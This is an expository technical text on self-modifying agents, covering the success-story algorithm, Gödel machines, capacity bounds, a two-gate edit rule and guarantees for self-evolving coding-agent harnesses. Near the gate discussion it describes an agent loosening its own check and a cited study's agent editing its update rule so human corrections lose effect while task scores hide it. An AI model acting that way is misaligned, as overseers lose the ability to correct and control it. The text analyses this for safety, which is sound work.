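An agent that cannot foresee the effects of an edit to itself can try the edit and see whether rewards improve. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) used a rule of this kind, the success-story algorithm, in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They also applied it to learners whose policy contains the procedure for modifying that policy.

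Before each edit, the algorithm saves the old version and records a checkpoint. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the checkpoints of the edits still in force. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the criterion as

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

The average reward since each edit must be higher than the average since the edit before it. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the latest edit and checks again.

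Suppose an agent edits itself at steps 400 and 700 and runs the check at step 1,000:

| Measured from | Steps | Reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1,000 | 390 | 0.39 |
| the edit at step 400 | 600 | 270 | 0.45 |
| the edit at step 700 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |

The agent has earned less per step since step 700 than since step 400, so the algorithm undoes the later edit. It keeps the earlier one because 0.45 is more than 0.39. All averages run up to the present, so an edit also gets credit for later improvements it made possible.

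The algorithm guarantees only that the surviving edits satisfy the criterion after each check. This guarantee is about past rewards, so it doesn't prove that the edits caused the improvement or that the improvement will last. If rewards rose at step 400 because of a change in the environment, a harmful edit made at the same time could survive.

The criterion also doesn't detect when an agent loses the ability to learn. In the typical run, the three-armed agent that stopped learning when it first pulled arm 3 earned about 0.503 per step before that pull and about 0.51 afterward. The success-story algorithm would eventually count this as an improvement, because it compares the agent's rewards only with its past rewards, not with the 0.69 per step the agent could have earned if it had kept learning.

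### Requiring a proof of benefit

A Gödel machine edits its own code only after proving that the edit is worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that combines a proof searcher with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designer knows about the environment.

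The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may change any part of the code. According to the overview *2006* (2007), a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher itself.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can still search further and make a better rewrite later. For example, suppose it has found a rewrite that would raise the pump's value from 1 to 1.2, but a little more searching would find one that raises it to 1.6. The machine cannot prove that making the first rewrite is better than waiting, so it leaves its code unchanged. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test globally optimal. They are optimal relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method, so the machine may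 not end up with the best possible program.

If its axioms are true, every rewrite Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes to itself increases its expected reward compared with not making it. But the machine is not guaranteed to make any rewrites. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is beneficial. Other proofs may exist but take too long to find. Trying all proofs in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The machine's searcher instead tests programs that generate proofs. Its speed is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be huge.

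A machine that never finds a proof keeps its initial problem solver. If that solver is Q-learning and the premises of the classical theorem hold, its table still converges to Q\*. A machine that rewrites itself has a guarantee about expected reward, but no guarantee that its new code will converge.

The 2020 survey calls the success-story algorithm, when combined with a self-modifying policy, a computationally stable Gödel machine. This is misleading, because a Gödel machine must prove that an edit will help before making it. The success-story algorithm makes edits without such a proof and can undo those that turn out badly.

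### Edits that make the agent too flexible

Most practical systems test their edits on data instead of using proofs. These tests can mislead if the edits make the agent flexible enough to fit any data. Wang and colleagues worked out when such flexibility destroys the ability to learn. They studied supervised learning, where a program sees correctly labeled examples and predicts the labels of new ones.

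The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of predictors is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label yes or no in every possible combination. For example, predictors that label every number above some threshold "yes" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". Predictors that use the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1. Polynomials of degree up to 9 can therefore fit any labels on ten different numbers, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the polynomial will label the next one correctly.

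A family of predictors is learnable here if, for any chosen distance and any chosen probability below 1, some fixed number of examples is enough to get within that distance of the family's best predictor with that probability, wherever the examples come from. An agent's reachable set contains every predictor it could reach through edits that its own decision rule would accept. Wang and colleagues proved that this set is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, by applying a classical theorem about fixed families to it.

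Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. If each version of the agent contains a single fixed predictor, each has a VC dimension of zero. But if the agent can switch to any predictor, the combined set of predictors can fit any labels.

An agent can cross the boundary through edits that each look reasonable. For example, it might raise the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves the fit to its current data. If nothing limits the degree, the capacity of the reachable set can grow forever. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens if the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself and a suitable edit is always available. Without such a bonus, the growth might stop on its own.

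An agent that crosses the boundary has no guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it encounters, as large neural networks often do.

A bounded VC dimension doesn't guarantee that an agent can still learn after it edits away its memory. Thresholds on the whole numbers have a VC dimension of 1, but a learner with only ten possible memory states can store at most ten thresholds. For any other threshold, there is a source of data on which the learner keeps making mistakes.

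### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues also give a rule for staying on the safe side of the boundary. The agent trains on one sample and tests its edits on a separate validation sample. It accepts an edit only if both of these conditions hold:

- The error on the validation sample falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- All predictors in the new version belong to a fixed reference family whose VC dimension is at most K.

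Here τ is a margin that the designer chooses, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in the reference family has a validation error within ε of its true error. The old predictor's true error may be up to ε lower than measured and the new one's up to ε higher, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ guarantees a true improvement of at least τ.

The required ε is of order √((K + log(1/p))/n) for n validation examples, where p is the allowed probability of failure. Wang and colleagues leave the constant open. If it is 1, p is 0.05 and τ is 0.01, the gate demands these improvements:

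| Capacity limit K | Validation examples | Required fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.073 |

In the first case, an agent with an error rate of 30 per cent would have to reduce it to about 22 per cent in a single edit to pass the gate. In the third case, the agent could never pass, because the required reduction of 64 percentage points is larger than its error rate. The gate therefore rejects many real improvements, especially small ones.

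Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number of accepted edits is at most the gap between the initial error and the lowest error in the reference family, divided by τ. If these errors are 0.30 and 0.10, the limit is 20 edits. The gate implies a tighter limit. With K = 10 and 10,000 examples, each edit must lower the error on the same validation sample by 0.082, and an error of 0.30 can fall by that much only three times.

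The agent can reuse the validation sample for any number of edits, because ε covers the entire reference family at once. The designer must choose the family and the thresholds before seeing the sample. The theorem also guarantees that the last predictor is close to the best one in the last accepted version, with a gap that shrinks as the training sample grows. If the reference family contains a much better predictor elsewhere, the agent may never find an edit that leads there and passes the gate.

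These results require the gate to stay in place. An agent that would gain from an edit the gate rejects could loosen the gate first. A second gate could check changes to the first, but the agent might then edit the second gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or accepting only changes to it that preserve the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

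The gate also protects only the properties it measures. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same researchers, describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. The agent edits its update rule so that corrections have less and less effect. Its task performance can keep improving, so a test of that performance would not reveal the change. The researchers therefore argue that safety tests should also check whether an agent still responds to correction after editing itself.

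### Why bounded capacity is not enough for reinforcement learning

The capacity theorem and the two-gate rule assume that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so they are not results about reinforcement learning. When a reinforcement learner edits itself, it may act differently and visit different states, so data from before the edit may not represent what happens afterward. Successive observations also depend on each other. Wang and colleagues write that such cases need additional tools, such as corrections for the shift in the data or limits on how fast the environment drifts.

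Bounded capacity would also not be enough to make a reinforcement learner converge. The three-armed agent has a tiny capacity, with only three greedy policies to choose from, but it still fails because it stops collecting useful information.

One of their other results even points in the opposite direction from the Q-learning theorem. It concerns a learner that trains repeatedly on a fixed sample of m examples and can change its step sizes. If M is the sum of all its step sizes, the expected gap between its true error and its training error is at most proportional to

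M e^(βM)/m,

where β measures how quickly the gradient changes. With m = 1,000 and all constants equal to 1, the bound is about 0.005 for M = 1 and 440 for M = 10, so the guarantee requires a small M. Q-learning needs step sizes that add up to infinity. The two results don't contradict each other, because small steps prevent a learner from fitting the accidents of one sample too closely, while a Q-learner keeps receiving new data. But they show that a limit on self-modification from supervised learning can break a premise of the Q-learning theorem. The bound also excludes learners that choose their step sizes by looking at the training sample, as a self-modifying agent might want to do.

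### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some language model agents already edit their own software, usually by changing the harness (the prompts, code, tools and procedures around the model) while leaving the model itself fixed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* describes several such systems. Gödel Agent and SICA rewrite their own logic and code to do better on tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses evidence from failed tasks to improve its tools and workflows. It and its successor HyperAgents explore sequences of agent variants. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects variants to develop further based on how well their descendants perform.

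Despite their names, these machines do not require a proof before they change themselves. The evidence for them is benchmark results, which show how well particular versions did on particular tasks. An agent can get better at tasks it used to fail while getting worse at others, and some newer systems check for this. HarnessX looks for failures on tasks the agent had already solved. Self-Harness uses two sets of tasks and accepts an edit only if it raises the total score on at least one set without lowering it on the other. MOSS, which edits the source code of agents in production use, asks the user for approval and can restore the old version.

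The harness theory, from September 2026, gives conditions under which such checks guarantee an improvement. Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of the time, and an edit raises the expected reward on the tasks it fails by 0.2 on average, adding 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the overall reward. On the tasks it succeeds at, the average size of the change in expected reward is 0.05, counting gains and losses alike. Even if all these changes are losses, they lower the overall reward by only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the edit still raises it by at least 0.05.

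In practice, the agent has to estimate these quantities from a validation set, so the adoption rule subtracts an allowance for error. If the estimates of the contribution and of the average change may each be off by 0.02, and the failure rate by 0.01, the guaranteed gain is

0.08 − 0.02 − (0.6 + 0.01) × (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.017.

The agent adopts the edit because this number is positive.

These guaranteed gains add up over a series of edits, even though each edit depends on the earlier ones. The probability that any of the guarantees fails is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the steps. If that sum stays below 1 per cent over an endless run, then with probability at least 99 per cent the expected reward never falls and, since it cannot exceed 1, converges. The limit may still be poor, because an agent that never finds an acceptable edit also satisfies the theorem.

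The theorem assumes that the users' tasks come from the same distribution throughout and that the agent gets fresh validation data after each adopted edit. The reward and the rule for adopting edits must also stay fixed, so the agent cannot be allowed to change them. If the tasks drift, a further result guarantees the same gains minus the accumulated drift.

### Why reliable improvement stalls

The adoption rule stops accepting edits once the agent is good enough. Let Z be the failure rate, δ the allowed average change on tasks the agent handles successfully, and e the combined evaluation error. If the error bounds hold, the rule can accept an edit only while the expected reward is below

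1 − (1 − Z)δ − e.

With Z = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and e = 0.02, this ceiling is 0.935. Above it, the possible gain is too small to cover the losses that the rule allows for, even if an edit causes none. The harness theory therefore includes a second rule, which subtracts the losses measured for each edit instead of the maximum allowed, so it can accept improvements above the ceiling.

Even the better rule needs more data as the agent approaches a perfect score. Let u be the gap between the expected reward and 1. For a fixed failure rate, the number of evaluation runs any reliable test needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as 1/u, so halving the gap doubles this lower limit. The second rule has a guarantee if the number of test tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow like 1/u², up to logarithmic factors. Halving the gap then quadruples both numbers and multiplies the total number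 of runs by about sixteen.

An experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science coding problems, shows how cautious such rules can be. The researchers generated 288 edits by three methods and tested each on 48 validation tasks, and the rule accepted two of the edits. The researchers then ran the agents repeatedly on separate tasks and estimated that between 26 and 39 per cent of the edits from each method met the target. These estimates are rough, with a 90 per cent interval of 14 to 65 per cent for the method with the highest share.

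Meeting the target in this experiment did not guarantee an overall improvement. The target required a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and allowed an average change of 0.50 on the others. By the theory's condition, this guarantees an overall improvement only if the agent fails more than 90 per cent of the time. The rule also rejected one edit because 48 tasks were too few to establish the required contribution from failed tasks, although additional runs directly supported an overall gain of at least 0.056.

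An edit can also improve an agent and still end all further progress. The harness theory includes a constructed example of an agent whose first edit succeeds but leaves it with no chance of generating another acceptable one. A benchmark score for the new version would show only the improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this problem more directly by using the results of an agent's descendants, but those results cover only the descendants it has already tested.
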